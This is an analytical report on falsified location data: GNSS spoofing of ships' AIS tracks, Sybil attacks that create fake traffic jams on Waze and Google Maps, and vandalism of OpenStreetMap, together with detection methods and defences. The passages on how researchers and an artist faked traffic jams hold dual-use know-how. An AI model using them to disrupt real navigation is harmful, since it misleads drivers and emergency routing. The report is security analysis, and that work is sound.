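To test for false alarms, the researchers applied the method to 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported spoofing. It flagged a median of under 0.1% of vessels per port. Hamburg had the highest rate, at 0.8% (11 of 1,373 ships), which the researchers traced to shared identity numbers. Crowded water and reflected signals therefore don't seem to cause false alarms.

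However, Hong Kong is an awkward choice for this test. The paper places the centre of a corroborated zone about 25 km from the port's container terminals, yet the method flagged only 5 of the port's 5,900 ships. The spoofing may have been slight, or the strict definition of an episode may have missed most of it. The centre may also be where false tracks crossed while the ships themselves were elsewhere.

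Moving the 5 km limit to values between 2 and 10 km changed the number of episodes by about a third, but all 31 zones remained. Raising the persistence threshold, the share of reports in a window that must fail, from 70% to 90% left only 17 zones. Most of the zones that disappeared first had few ships.

Raymaker and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because the method misses small displacements, brief or patchy interference, and anything that affects only one ship. AIS reception is also poor in remote waters, so a blank area on the map may not be safe. Commercial counts are higher. Windward's *Top 6 Geopolitical Disruptions* (2025) reported more than 13,000 affected ships in the second quarter of 2025, but that was a later and more violent period, and the company probably counts more loosely.

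Calling the result a "lower bound" accounts for the spoofing the method misses, but it assumes that what the method finds is spoofing. The false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody has a record of where all these ships were. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2027 security conference raised the same concern.

The counts depend heavily on the definition. Counting every ship with even one impossible report raises the total from 13 ships to 1,196 in the Gulf of Mexico zone and from 7 to 403 in the Canary Islands zone. These are also the places where spoofing would be most surprising, and the dates are odd. The Gulf event happened on 31 December 2024, the same day as a sharp spike at the Canary Islands, across the Atlantic, and the Panama Canal event happened on 31 January. Unrelated transmitters could have been active on those days, but a software fault that appears at the end of a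 month or year could also explain the dates, and the paper does not rule this out.

There is some evidence against a fault of this kind. The researchers also found the Gulf event in public US government data, so the problem was not confined to Spire's feed. They showed that the day's solar storm came at a different time and was far too weak to explain the jumps. A fault in the ships' own equipment, or in how the researchers processed both datasets, remains possible.

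Some of the 13 corroborated zones match outside reports only loosely. The zone in the Gulf of Thailand, near Bangkok, received the top grade because of spoofing documented in Shanghai and elsewhere in China, more than 2,000 km away. The Baltic zones received no credit for outside reports, although interference from Kaliningrad is well known. The case for spoofing is very strong in the Black Sea, the Red Sea and off Gaza, and much weaker in the Gulf of Mexico and Panama.

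Even in the clearest cases, AIS data doesn't show who was responsible. It records the position a receiver calculated but nothing about the signal behind it, so the researchers could not locate any transmitter, and they present their explanations of motive as hypotheses.

### Ships that falsify their own position

The method sets aside some ships that appear to have falsified their own positions. The tanker Hyperion carried Russian oil, and several governments, including the United States and Britain, sanctioned it between January and July 2025. During the study it broadcast false positions inland near Vladivostok around the time of its voyages to China. Other ships on the same route at the same time showed nothing unusual, so regional spoofing is an unlikely explanation.

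Insurers and ports, both of which a tanker needs, treat a switched-off AIS as a warning sign. A false position keeps the broadcast going while hiding a visit to a particular terminal. It deceives only distant observers, such as regulators and commodity trackers, because anyone in the port can see the ship. Hyperion's false positions appeared only near ports.

Raymaker and colleagues compared the flagged ships with sanctions lists and identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that had probably falsified their positions. The range is wide because the upper figure includes ships with as few as one impossible report. Some of these ships may not have falsified anything, since other vessels sometimes broadcast a sanctioned ship's identity number as their own.

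### The Red Sea before the grounding

The study's data end three months before the MSC Antonia ran aground, but contain the same kind of false track. On 21 January 2025 the bulk carrier Charmous seemed to leave its course near Port Sudan and follow a straight line out to sea. At least 11 other ships within 50 km showed the same displacement at overlapping times. Their false tracks ran along the same latitude as the MSC Antonia's to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre.

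A match that close is hard to explain by chance and suggests that the same source was still operating in May. But the matching positions are false, so the two groups of ships were not necessarily in the same place. The zone's centre is near Port Sudan, across the sea from the grounding. The paper puts the earlier event five months before the grounding, but the interval was under four months.

Raymaker and colleagues write that nobody had previously documented this activity. The January tracks may well be new, but the danger was already public. Windward's *Top 5 Geopolitical Disruptions* (2025) named Sudan as a new centre of interference, with more than 180 affected ships in the first quarter of the year and none in the quarter before. The trade publication Marine Link (2025) covered the report on 9 April, a month before the grounding. The crew may or may not have seen these warnings.

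JMIC attributed the interference in the central Red Sea to Sudan's civil war, according to Baird Maritime's *Continued incidences of GPS interference, AIS spoofing reported in Middle East waters*. The interference continued after the grounding, and in October 2025 UKMTO (2025) reported a new concentration around Port Sudan. It also published a map of "AIS speed anomalies", the same kind of evidence the study uses.

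### The Strait of Hormuz before the 2026 war

Ships in the Strait of Hormuz have also reported suspicious navigation problems, possibly because of Iranian spoofing (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Suspected Spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz*, 2021). The Georgia Tech data show a zone of sustained interference there in the winter of 2024–25. In June 2025, during fighting between Iran and Israel, an insurer's *Safety Alert* (Forbes-Gearey, 2025) warned of more spoofing in the Persian Gulf.

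The number of affected ships rose sharply when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Windward counted nearly 1,100 within 24 hours and more than 1,650 on 7 March, according to India Shipping News' *GPS Jamming rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*. Traffic through the strait almost stopped, although rocket and drone attacks were also keeping ships away. Humphreys said he was "quite certain" that Iran was responsible for the spoofing.

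Raymaker and colleagues argue that detecting their zone more than a year before the war shows the predictive value of this kind of monitoring. The detection does show that the area was already unsafe for navigation by GNSS, which a captain could have used. But interference there had been public knowledge since at least 2021, and nothing in the ship tracks indicated that a war was coming. The paper's approximate centre for the zone is also near Abu Dhabi, more than 200 km from the narrowest part of the strait.

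### Interference off Long Beach

On the night of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, radioed the local traffic service that they had lost GPS. Haley and Goward (2026) report in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* that the interference lasted about an hour and covered an area more than 100 miles across. Nearby aircraft had similar trouble. All the ships reached port safely.

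The Coast Guard and its partners had identified a GPS test as the probable source, according to the local harbour safety committee's minutes of 4 February. FAA's *GPS Interference Testing at Point Mugu, CA 27 JAN* (2026), a notice to pilots, had announced tests at a nearby US military range from 27 January to 2 February.

Accounts differ on whether the ships were affected by jamming or spoofing. Haley and Goward say the position jumps in the AIS data were consistent with spoofing. The RNT Foundation's *LA/Long Beach VTIS Records Spoofing Event in January 2026 GPS Test Window* (2026) describes a spoofing event in its headline but refers to both spoofing and jamming in its text. Goward is the foundation's president, so the two accounts are not independent.

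The evidence fits jamming at least as well as spoofing. The crews reported outages, and one ship's AIS went silent for nearly an hour, probably because its receiver had no valid position to send. A container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, but a receiver that is losing its signals can also produce wildly wrong positions. The largest jumps lasted only a few minutes and were erratic, unlike the steady false line off Port Sudan. Without a recording of the signals, neither explanation can be ruled out.

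The Georgia Tech method would probably not have counted the event, because the jumps were too brief to make up an episode. The Coast Guard publishes its test schedule monthly, but Haley and Goward suspect that many of the mariners did not know about the test, since GPS trouble is rare in American waters.

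## Fake drivers on live traffic maps

A vehicle on a live traffic map may be invented, whereas a ship that appears in the wrong place on a tracking map is usually real. Google Maps and Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013, can't observe the road directly to check that a car is there.

### From phone speeds to a red line

Like Google Maps, Waze estimates traffic speeds from its users' phones and lets drivers report hazards. It has never published how it combines the speeds, so outside researchers worked it out by experiment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ghost Riders*, found that a road turned red when its estimated speed fell below a threshold that depended on the speed limit. For a highway with a 65 mph limit, the threshold was 40 mph. When a fast group and a slow group of cars passed the same spot, the estimate leaned towards the larger group:

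estimated speed = (M × n₁ + A × n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of cars in the larger group and M is their speed, n₂ is the number in the smaller group, and A is the ordinary average over all the cars. Suppose nine cars pass at 60 mph and a tenth drives at 10 mph because its driver is looking for an address. The ordinary average is 55 mph, but the formula gives 59.5 mph, so one odd reading barely matters. But the formula shares a weakness with all majority voting, because whoever supplies most of the cars largely sets the speed. The researchers inferred this formula about a decade ago, and Waze may have changed it since.

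The server predicts each route's travel time from the estimated speeds and moves a driver to a detour once the detour becomes faster than the congested road. Waze handled hazard reports differently, showing them as icons and leaving the choice of route to the driver, according to *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2014).

A phone calculates its own position and sends the result as a few numbers. The server receives the same kind of message whether the phone is in a car, is on a desk or does not exist. Wang and colleagues point out that no widely deployed tool can authenticate a phone's location, and that few can tell a real phone from software imitating one.

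### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to gain far more influence than a single participant should have. J. R. Douceur described the problem under that name in 2002. It affects any system that counts participants without knowing whether they are separate people, including online polls, product reviews and OSM, where the false identities are invented accounts. On a traffic map, they are called Sybil devices.

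### A false jam on a campus

In 2014 Shir Yadid and Meital Ben Sinai, fourth-year students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel, used fake cars to make Waze show a traffic jam that did not exist. The map showed a red line on a campus road, with traffic moving at 8 km/h. Waze then changed its recommended route from a 1.5 km, three-minute drive to a 1.6 km, four-minute drive. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the fake cars stopped.

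Atherton wrote in *Israeli Students Spoof Waze App With Fake Traffic Jam* that the students had used thousands of fake users, but the paper they wrote with two colleagues reports that the successful jam used only 15 fake drivers. The smaller number is more worrying because it means almost anyone with the skill could carry out the attack.

The researchers avoided major roads and chose the campus because it was small and fairly closed off, and because many real Waze users drove there, which made the test more convincing. Some of those drivers may have seen the false jam, though the detour would have added only about a minute to their trips. The team did not test false road closures because it considered the risk to other drivers too great.

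The students' advisers told Waze how the attack worked, but Atherton reported no reply from the company. Ben Sinai and colleagues recommended that Waze link each account to a verified phone number and compare a phone's claimed position with the mobile phone mast it is using. An attacker would then need many SIM cards and equipment near the target road. The researchers had less faith in spotting fake drivers by their behaviour, because a skilled attacker could imitate a human driver.

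### The Santa Barbara study

A team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, first posted its work in August 2015 as *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*. *Ghost Riders*, the 2018 journal version, adds the team's dealings with Waze. The team showed that a single fake car could turn a road red on the map when no real Waze users were nearby. This worked on three roads in Texas and on 18 others in five more American states and British Columbia. With more fake cars, the team could outvote simulated normal traffic.

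The false jams stayed within Waze, but false reports of accidents and roadworks appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, with no further check. The researchers also found that fake devices could follow individual Waze users, and this finding became the better-known part of their work.

The university's ethics board approved the study. The team worked on rural roads, mostly between 3 and 5 a.m., and constantly scanned the area for real Waze users. The team stopped a test if one came near, which happened twice. The false reports also appeared on Google Maps, and the scan could not detect people using only that app. Few of them were probably on those roads at that hour.

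Waze staff did not notice the tests, according to Softpedia (2016). The researchers tried to tell the company through contacts in Google's security and Android teams, and when that failed they reached Niels Provos, a Google security engineer, who passed the findings on. In October 2015 they saw that the app now sent a phone's position only while the user was driving, which cut the data it shared by nearly 90%. Waze documented the change as a way to save energy.

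Waze responded publicly only after an April 2016 news story for which the team had tracked a reporter, with her consent, for three days. SlashGear's *Waze* reported that the company said it had added safeguards within 24 hours to stop fake drivers "from affecting system behavior" and was deliberately giving few details about the safeguards. Waze also denied that anyone had carried out such attacks on people without their consent, according to PhoneArena's *Waze closes exploit that allowed ghost drivers to track users*.

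The researchers told Waze that their attack still worked after the update, and began working with the company in May 2016. Waze then required users to verify a phone number before they could see identifying details of nearby drivers, but the researchers bypassed this check too. At their suggestion, Waze also removed the identifiers that could be used to recognise the same driver on different trips. These changes protect drivers from being followed but do much less to prevent false traffic jams.

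### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 smartphones in it through Berlin. Google Maps showed the streets he walked along as jammed, including one outside Google's office. A few years earlier, Weckert had noticed that a May Day demonstration appeared on the map as a huge traffic jam, although there were hardly any cars nearby.

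Every reading in this case was true. The phones were real, each had its own SIM card and Google account, and they reported their true locations. The error came from Google assuming that a crowd of slow phones meant a queue of cars. This was still effectively a Sybil attack, because one person was posing as 99 drivers.

Google did not dispute Weckert's video, which early coverage said might have been faked, and a spokesperson confirmed that the service normally treats many devices in one place as evidence of a jam, according to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*. Weckert also said that the street went back to normal when a car using Google Maps drove past, so genuine data from one car was enough to correct the map, at least on a quiet street.

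Neither 9to5Google nor Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) mentions steps to protect other drivers, like those the two university teams had taken, or reports that anyone was held up. Google replied light-heartedly that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries, but "we haven't quite cracked traveling by wagon". By late February the company had not contacted Weckert.

### Phones that vouch for one another

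Wang and colleagues wanted a defence that needed no new hardware. They proposed using the fact that two real phones sometimes pass each other on the road, which a fake phone can never do.

When two phones report that they are within about 80 metres of each other, the server sends one of them a random string of characters. That phone broadcasts the string as the name of a WiFi network, and the other phone reports any network name it picks up to the server. If the strings match, the two phones must have been within WiFi range, and the server records a link between them. In the team's road tests at about 65 mph, phones less than 80 metres apart completed this check 98% of the time, while phones more than 140 metres apart rarely did.

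Over weeks and months, the links form a graph, a network of points joined by lines. Pairs of phones that meet often get a stronger link. The server also needs a few points it can trust from the start, such as the WiFi hotspots of hotels at known addresses. A phone that connects through one of these hotspots gets a link to it.

In this invented example, H is a trusted hotel hotspot, and B, C and D are the phones of real drivers. G is the attacker's own phone, and F1, F2 and F3 are fakes. H is linked to B and C, and B, C and D are all linked to one another. The attacker has driven past D once, which linked G to D. The attacker has also linked G and the three fakes to one another, which is easy because one person controls them all.

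To rank the phones, the team adapted SybilRank, an algorithm that a large social network had already used to find fake accounts. It starts a random walk at a trusted point and, at each step, follows one of the available links at random. After a few steps it calculates the chance of being at each point and divides this by the number of links there, because well-connected points attract more visits anyway. With four steps from H and links of equal strength, the results are:

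| Point | Links | Chance of ending there | Score (chance ÷ links) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (trusted hotspot) | 2 | 22.2% | 11.1 |
| B (real) | 3 | 20.4% | 6.8 |
| C (real) | 3 | 20.4% | 6.8 |
| D (real) | 3 | 25.0% | 8.3 |
| G (attacker's phone) | 4 | 3.7% | 0.9 |
| F1, F2 and F3 (fake), each | 3 | 2.8% | 0.9 |

The lowest-scoring real phone has about seven times the score of any phone in the attacker's group. A walk can enter that group only through the link between D and G, which it rarely takes. Adding a thousand more fakes behind G would not create another way in, so all the fakes would share the same small chance of being reached. To raise their scores, the attacker has to go out with real phones and meet more real drivers.

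### How accurate it was

The team tested this defence in a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake devices. It measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen fake ranks below a randomly chosen real user, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When all the fakes were behind one real phone, accuracy was above 0.98, even if that phone had collected 50,000 links to real users. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones on the road to reduce accuracy to 0.5.

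Smaller groups were harder to find, with the result falling from 0.99 for 100 fakes to 0.95 for 50 and 0.90 for 20. Wang and colleagues considered this effective, but 0.90 means that about 1,000 of the 10,000 real users looked more suspicious than the average fake. The service could not catch most of the 20 fakes without also restricting hundreds of real drivers. The Technion jam used only 15 fake drivers, so the defence is weakest against attacks of a size already shown to work.

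The results also depend on several assumptions. The team had no large public record of which drivers meet, and collecting one from Waze would have raised privacy problems, so it simulated the meetings with a model in which a few people meet many others and most meet few. It also waited until 99.9% of the simulated users had joined the network before testing. Real drivers form clusters by city, and a town with few links to the outside and no trusted hotspot would look much like a group of fake drivers. The team therefore advised Waze to spread its trusted points across regions.

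Weckert's phones would probably have passed, because they were real and could have exchanged strings with those of passing drivers. The defence makes each fake driver cost roughly as much as a real phone. Weckert took more than a year to assemble 99 phones for a single day, which suggests that needing real phones would deter many people, though probably not a government.

### What it would cost drivers

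Waze would have to keep a record of which accounts had been near each other and how often. The strings are random and change, so a stranger could not use them to identify a phone, but the company could read the whole record. Waze already receives its users' positions and could work out many of these meetings itself. But the graph works only if the company keeps it for months, while a speed reading is useless after an hour.

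The check should use little battery power. A WiFi scan took one or two seconds in the team's tests, and each phone would need to repeat the check only occasionally, perhaps every few months.

Quiet roads are a harder problem because a driver who rarely passes another Waze user collects few links and so looks suspicious. The team suggested giving new accounts, and people who refuse WiFi access, less weight in the traffic estimate. In a city this would hardly matter, but on a rural road one of these users might have the only phone, and the map would lose its only live reading. Giving that phone full weight would let a single fake car falsify the road's traffic estimate.

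The researchers told Waze about the defence. *Ghost Riders* describes work to improve the app's security as ongoing and does not report that Waze had adopted the graph.

### What Google and Waze say now

Both companies forbid false data. Google treats fraudulent or malicious data on its maps as spam and bans users involved in it. In its May 2026 terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), Waze tells users "don't intentionally submit false information, reports or map edits". Under a moderation policy updated in July 2026, Waze can suspend or block an account, and it typically responds to complaints within ten business days. False reports in the university tests disappeared after 20 to 30 minutes, so moderation can punish a person who files one but will rarely be quick enough to protect anyone from it.

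Other drivers provide the faster check. How long a report stays on the map depends on their responses, according to Waze's *Report police sightings*, and one person's "not there" does not seem to be enough to remove it. Motor1 says that Waze can block people who report excessively, and cites Reddit users who believe that each account has a reputation score. Waze had not answered Motor1's questions when the article appeared.

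Google Maps now labels the reports it gets from Waze and lets users confirm or dismiss them, according to Android Central's *Google Maps is getting smarter with Waze's help*. This improves on the system the Santa Barbara team found, where reports arrived without any check. But a driver who sees the same hazard in both apps may be looking at one person's report.

These rules and checks apply to what people type or tap. Neither company's policy explains how it screens the phone speeds that determine the map's colours, which all three demonstrations successfully manipulated. Keeping such details secret makes sense, but it means outsiders can't tell whether a false jam would be harder to create now than in 2020.

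### Whether anyone has been harmed

There appears to be no documented case of a Sybil attack on Waze or Google Maps that harmed anyone. This is fairly weak evidence that none has happened, because a false jam disappears within half an hour and the drivers who avoided it never learn that the road was clear.

In early 2015, hundreds of Miami police officers reportedly joined Waze and deliberately filed false police sightings because they objected to the app showing where police were. The account comes from NBC 6, a local television station, through a reposted article, *Miami cops enter false data into Waze as revenge for revealing locations*. The officers were real people with one account each, and police sightings don't change the route Waze recommends.

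Cases where Google Maps wrongly showed major roads as closed are a better guide to the possible harm. One occurred near Wiesbaden in March 2026. On 29 May 2025, at the start of a holiday weekend, Google Maps for several hours showed motorways across Germany as closed. Drivers caused jams on the alternative routes, and confused people called the police, according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025). TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed* (2025) noted that drivers who checked Apple Maps, or even Waze, could see that traffic was moving freely.

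Later that year the app showed Reykjanesbraut, a road in Iceland, as closed for 24 hours. An official at the road authority told the Iceland Monitor that contacting Google "isn't always easy" (*Google fixes the error that showed Reykjanesbraut as closed*, 2025). In September 2026 the app falsely showed the A9 in Scotland as closed and sent traffic in both directions onto a single-lane road through several villages. According to *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026), some drivers had to reverse out, others sped past people's homes, and users still reported trouble days after Google said it had fixed the fault.

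Nobody has shown that any of these closures was an attack, and deCourville describes the Scottish one as a software glitch. The closures show how many drivers will follow a false closure, and how long a correction can take even when the road authority knows the road is open. In each case, some drivers probably ignored the map and drove along the "closed" road with their phones on, so Google may have had readings that contradicted the closure.

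Map companies can get better closure data from the agencies that close the roads. According to Mitchell's *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*, the mapping software company Esri now lets public agencies send closures directly to Google Maps and Waze, and more than 100 communities already share theirs through its wider programme. An agency's closure is easier to trace than a stranger's report, but a false entry in such a feed could reach both apps at once.

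## Malicious edits to OpenStreetMap and the services that copy it

A city that finds a false road closure on Google Maps has to persuade Google to remove it. On OSM, any registered user can make the correction, and it takes effect almost at once, but vandals have the same access.

### How an edit works

OSM represents the world with three kinds of object. A node is a point with coordinates. A way is a line or outline that joins nodes in order, such as a road or the walls of a house. A relation groups objects that belong together, such as the streets on a bus route. Tags attached to an object describe it, for example by giving its name or the direction of a one-way street.

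To edit OpenStreetMap, a user creates an account, makes changes in a browser or a separate program, and uploads them as a changeset, usually with a short comment. The changes enter the public database immediately, without anyone approving them first. The server keeps every earlier version of each object, with the account name and the time of the change.

To revert an edit, a volunteer uploads the old version again as the newest one. This is simple unless somebody has changed the object since, in which case restoring the old version may also erase good work. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism* advises people unfamiliar with the tools to ask for help. Ways, which are lines connecting nodes, add another difficulty because they have no coordinates of their own. Moving a node bends every way that passes through it, but the way's history shows no change.

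Under OpenStreetMap's norms, volunteers should assume good faith. If an edit is doubtful, they should write to its author and wait 24 to 48 hours before reverting it. If a significant number of edits are provably malicious or obscene, they can revert them before asking the author about them.

### Why a fix at the source does not fix the copies

Most people who see OSM data see a copy of it. Even the map on OSM's own website is made of stored images, called tiles, which the server redraws from time to time. During a wave of vandalism in 2023, some damaged tiles stayed visible longer than users expected, according to the *DWG Activity Report Q3 2023* from the OpenStreetMap Foundation, the non-profit behind the project. DWG stands for Data Working Group, the Foundation's volunteer moderators. Technical changes later that year largely solved the problem with the tiles.

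The Foundation has no such control over outside companies. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and many others use OSM data, often mixed with data from elsewhere, and each decides when to take a fresh copy. Until a company updates its copy, its customers see the old version. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism detection* lists a case in which Apple showed the mistakes of amateur mappers in Afghanistan because it was using old OSM data.

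In 2018 a vandal replaced place names around New York City in OpenStreetMap with antisemitic ones. Volunteers quickly reverted the edits, but the false names had already reached Mapbox, which supplies maps to other companies. They then appeared in Snapchat, on the property site Zillow and in the app of the city's bike-share scheme. None of these services had taken the data directly from OpenStreetMap, and the volunteers could not correct the copies held by Mapbox or its customers.

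Copying on a schedule filters out some vandalism. If a service copies the map once a day, an edit that lasts two hours at a random time has about a one-in-twelve chance of being copied. But a copied error stays in the service's data for a full day, or longer if the service updates less often.

People also blame OSM for errors it does not contain. In late 2023, a well-known phone brand's map sent cars down unsuitable private roads in North Yorkshire, England. The complaint went to OSM's Data Working Group, whose moderators asked the supplier to correct its map, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q4 2023*.

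### Contractors and game players

In January 2012, OSM representatives reported that someone using a Google internet address in India had extensively vandalised the map, including by reversing the direction of one-way streets. Google told the technology site ReadWriteWeb that two contractors were responsible, and that they had acted for themselves and no longer worked on its projects, according to the news report *Sources*. A mapping company had trusted these contractors, but they had no special powers on OSM. Their position mattered mainly because the address could be traced to an employer, which could then remove them.

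Some players of the mobile game Pokémon Go falsify the map for a different reason. The game uses OSM data, so they add nonexistent features to gain an advantage. Juhász, Novack, Hochmair and Qiao, whose study of these edits is listed on the OpenStreetMap Wiki, found that the vandalism tended to be short-lived.

### The removal of Russian names

In August 2023 a very large number of accounts began deleting Russian-language names from objects around the world. snoozingnewt (2023) warned other mappers in an OSM diary entry that moderators had already blocked more than 4,600 accounts. A post in the forum thread *The new rate limiting prevents participants to Missing Maps mapathons from saving buildings* mentions a wave, probably this one, that deleted the names of more than 400,000 objects.

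The edits reached at least one working system. A commenter under the diary entry worked for a Russian municipal body that monitors public transport, and its tracking software used OSM as one of its maps. About 12 hours earlier, the body had started receiving complaints about strange names.

According to the Foundation's report, the accounts appeared to be machine-made and the edits were usually scripted. Some accounts had names resembling those of established mappers. Moderators also had to deal with unfounded complaints about people who were repairing the damage.

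The figure of 4,600 counts blocked accounts, whether or not they damaged the map. Moderators had learned to recognise many of them before they made an edit. One moderator later wrote that he had issued about 8,000 blocks, mostly in this period and mostly to accounts that had not yet edited. So the figure shows how much effort the vandals put into creating accounts, and probably overstates how many of those accounts changed anything.

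### The attack on the map of Israel

On 20 October 2023, two weeks after Hamas's attack on Israel and while Israeli aircraft were bombing Gaza, two members of the Israeli mappers' Telegram group said that a stranger had left offensive comments on their recent edits. One of them noticed that the stranger was also deleting and distorting map data in Israel. The next day the group realised that three newly registered users were doing the same on a large scale. Grinberger and Minghini (2024) reconstructed these events from chat and forum records in *What happens when VGI is threatened* (VGI is volunteered geographic information). The comments on the changesets made it clear that the motive was political.

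On the evening of Saturday 21 October, one user deleted the map of Tel Aviv. Israeli volunteers soon noticed and stopped the user, according to CTech's *Anti-Israel activists attempt to 'wipe Tel Aviv off the map'*. The Data Working Group banned the accounts involved, but over the next few days new accounts replaced them and made tens of thousands of similar edits. Another user retaliated by redrawing the map to "annex" part of the Gaza Strip to Israel.

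zstadler (2023), in *Limit number of edits per user and day*, a discussion among OSM's developers, measured what a single account had done. In just under three hours that Saturday it uploaded 99 changesets, which altered 216,722 nodes, or about 1,200 a minute. It changed many of them more than once, so a volunteer who undid only the latest edit might restore an earlier piece of vandalism.

The vandals' scripts distorted any object that crossed Israel, including coastlines that continue well past its borders. This caused errors in Gaza and as far away as Cyprus, Turkey and Crete.

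Some well-meaning volunteers added to the work by reverting objects one at a time while the moderators were running automatic reverts over the same area, so the scripts could no longer identify the last good version. The moderators improved their scripts considerably during the attack, and the later clean-up was faster. Still, zstadler (2023), in *Add the ability to rate limit edits*, reported spending more than three weeks reverting the vandalism and undoing attempts to redraw the affected areas.

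Harel M (2023) wrote in *Limit number of edits per user and day* that some of the most experienced people in the Israeli group began to question whether to go on mapping. Volunteers can repair a database, but replacing one who quits after years of mapping may be harder.

### The editing limit

Developers had discussed a cap on edits since at least August 2019, when mmd (2019), in *Limit number of edits per user and day*, was still unsure what form the cap should take. After the attack on Israel's map, an Israeli mapper asked in the Telegram group whether anyone had done anything to prevent a repeat, and a member of the Data Working Group suggested asking the developers. Several Israeli mappers did, and the limit soon followed.

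Grinberger and Minghini see both strength and weakness in this episode. The project adapted quickly because moderators, developers and local mappers could talk directly, but a handful of people reacting to a local event changed the rules for the whole world without general agreement. *What happens when VGI is threatened* (2025), a paper on the same events, describes a project that needed to become less vulnerable but wanted to stay open.

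New accounts can now make up to 1,000 edits an hour on their first day, and this limit rises to 100,000 an hour over the first week. A square building takes five edits, one for each corner and one for the outline, so a new account can add about 200 buildings an hour. Under the starting limit, the account that altered over 216,000 nodes around Tel Aviv in three hours could have made only about 3,000 edits, less than 2% of that number.

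OSM also restricted account creation, which matters because a per-account limit does little against someone with thousands of accounts. The Foundation says the two measures together ended the Russian-name vandalism.

### Who pays for it

The limit also stops people who are trying to help. Humanitarian organisations hold one-to-three-hour "mapathons", where volunteers trace buildings and roads from satellite images of places relief workers need to reach. Many participants create their account at the event and start mapping after 15 to 60 minutes of training.

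In November 2023 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that people at several of its mapathons could not save their work. At another event, in Žilina, Slovakia, the limit blocked five newcomers. They could try again later, but the organisers worried about losing the quickest learners, who might have become regular mappers. Some experienced mappers had little sympathy and thought beginners should draw fewer buildings more carefully. Moderators had also found that newcomers who edited very fast often did poor work.

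*Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers*, by HeiGIT, a geographic research institute in Heidelberg, measured how common the problem was. It covered the 132,423 people who made their first edit between 1 January and 22 October 2023, before the limit existed. Of these, 3,304 (2.5%) had made more than 1,000 edits within a single hour, and 1,904 of those (58%) had worked on projects of the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which coordinates this kind of mapping.

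Only 294 of the 3,304 people the limit would have stopped had been blocked by moderators, and another 134 had since lost or deleted their accounts, so at least 87% were probably not vandals. But those 134 accounts made 39,978 of the 58,193 changesets that would have hit the limit, while humanitarian mappers made 9,462, so most of the affected changesets were probably vandalism.

HeiGIT suggested raising the limit to 2,000 or 2,500 edits an hour. A limit of 2,000 would affect 312 humanitarian mappers instead of 1,904. A developer who examined the same data agreed that a higher limit would be more selective, since vandalism made up 78% of the changesets blocked at 1,000 and 95% of those blocked at 2,500. But the higher limit would also let through about 12,000 more malicious changesets, which volunteers would have to clean up.

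The sample period included the Russian-name attacks, which is a problem for both sides. More than half of the affected changesets were in Ukraine, where nearly all high-volume editing by newcomers at the time was vandalism. In a quiet year, the limit would stop about as many mapathon volunteers but far fewer vandals. HeiGIT also raised the idea of applying a limit only in certain regions, which would spare most humanitarian projects but would require predicting where the next attack will happen.

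OSM has kept the lower figure for new accounts. In August 2025, Woazboat (2025) reported in *Add the ability to rate limit edits* that an experienced mapper with a new account had tried to upload about 1,100 objects and hit the limit, which is meant to protect against vandalism. The buildings came out scrambled, presumably because the server had accepted some of the moved corners and refused the rest.

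### The people who clean up

Local mappers deal with most bad edits. They have websites that list suspicious changesets and programs that flag them. A few of these programs use machine learning. Serious cases go to the Data Working Group, which can block accounts. Its mildest sanction is a block of zero hours, which ends as soon as the user logs in and reads a message from the moderators.

The Data Working Group (DWG) is small, with 13 active members in the third quarter of 2023, when the Russian names disappeared. The five busiest handled 93% of the cases. The group opened 1,151 tickets that quarter, up from 573 in the quarter before, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q2 2023*. Part of the increase came from copying over more reports from the website. Without those, tickets rose from 430 to 713. The median time to a first reply was still only six hours.

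Volunteer moderation also produces disputes, and a careless revert can do the same damage as a malicious edit. In *My changesets reverted without even an attempt to contact me*, Liotier (2026) complained on 24 November 2026 that a very experienced user had undone three of his large changesets around Kampala, Uganda, and left distorted shapes behind. He said he would gladly have fixed any errors if someone had told him about them. This is only his account, but it shows why the norms ask people to contact a mapper before reverting their work.

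According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, there are no known cases of anyone going to court for vandalising OSM, although many countries have computer-crime laws that might apply. Contributors disagree about whether such vandalism counts as a cyberattack. In the forum thread *Cyber attacks in the OSM space*, some argued that a cyberattack requires unauthorised access, which a vandal with a valid account does not need. Another replied that the biggest threat comes from people who make malicious edits "through the front door".

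### Attacks since the limit

The limit did not end the attacks. In May 2024 Tom Hughes, who had written the code for the editing limit, referred to "recent attacks" in *Ideas for combating vandalism* (Hughes, 2024) and disagreed that the project needed to do much more about them. He proposed a change to osm2pgsql, a program that loads OSM data into the databases used to draw maps. He expected the change to prevent that type of edit from causing significant disruption.

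This kind of fix is meant to keep bad edits that get into the database off the finished map. It could protect any service that uses the updated program. But the false data would stay in the database until someone reverted it, and a service that loads the data in some other way would not be protected.

On 10 October 2025, South Korean media presented OSM as a security threat, according to *Removing names from Military landuse areas*, and a wave of deletions seems to have followed. Users removed military bases, transmission stations and power plants. In *KennyDap's Diary*, KennyDap described a week in late November and early December in which he reverted hundreds of changes and helped moderators ban more than 50 accounts.

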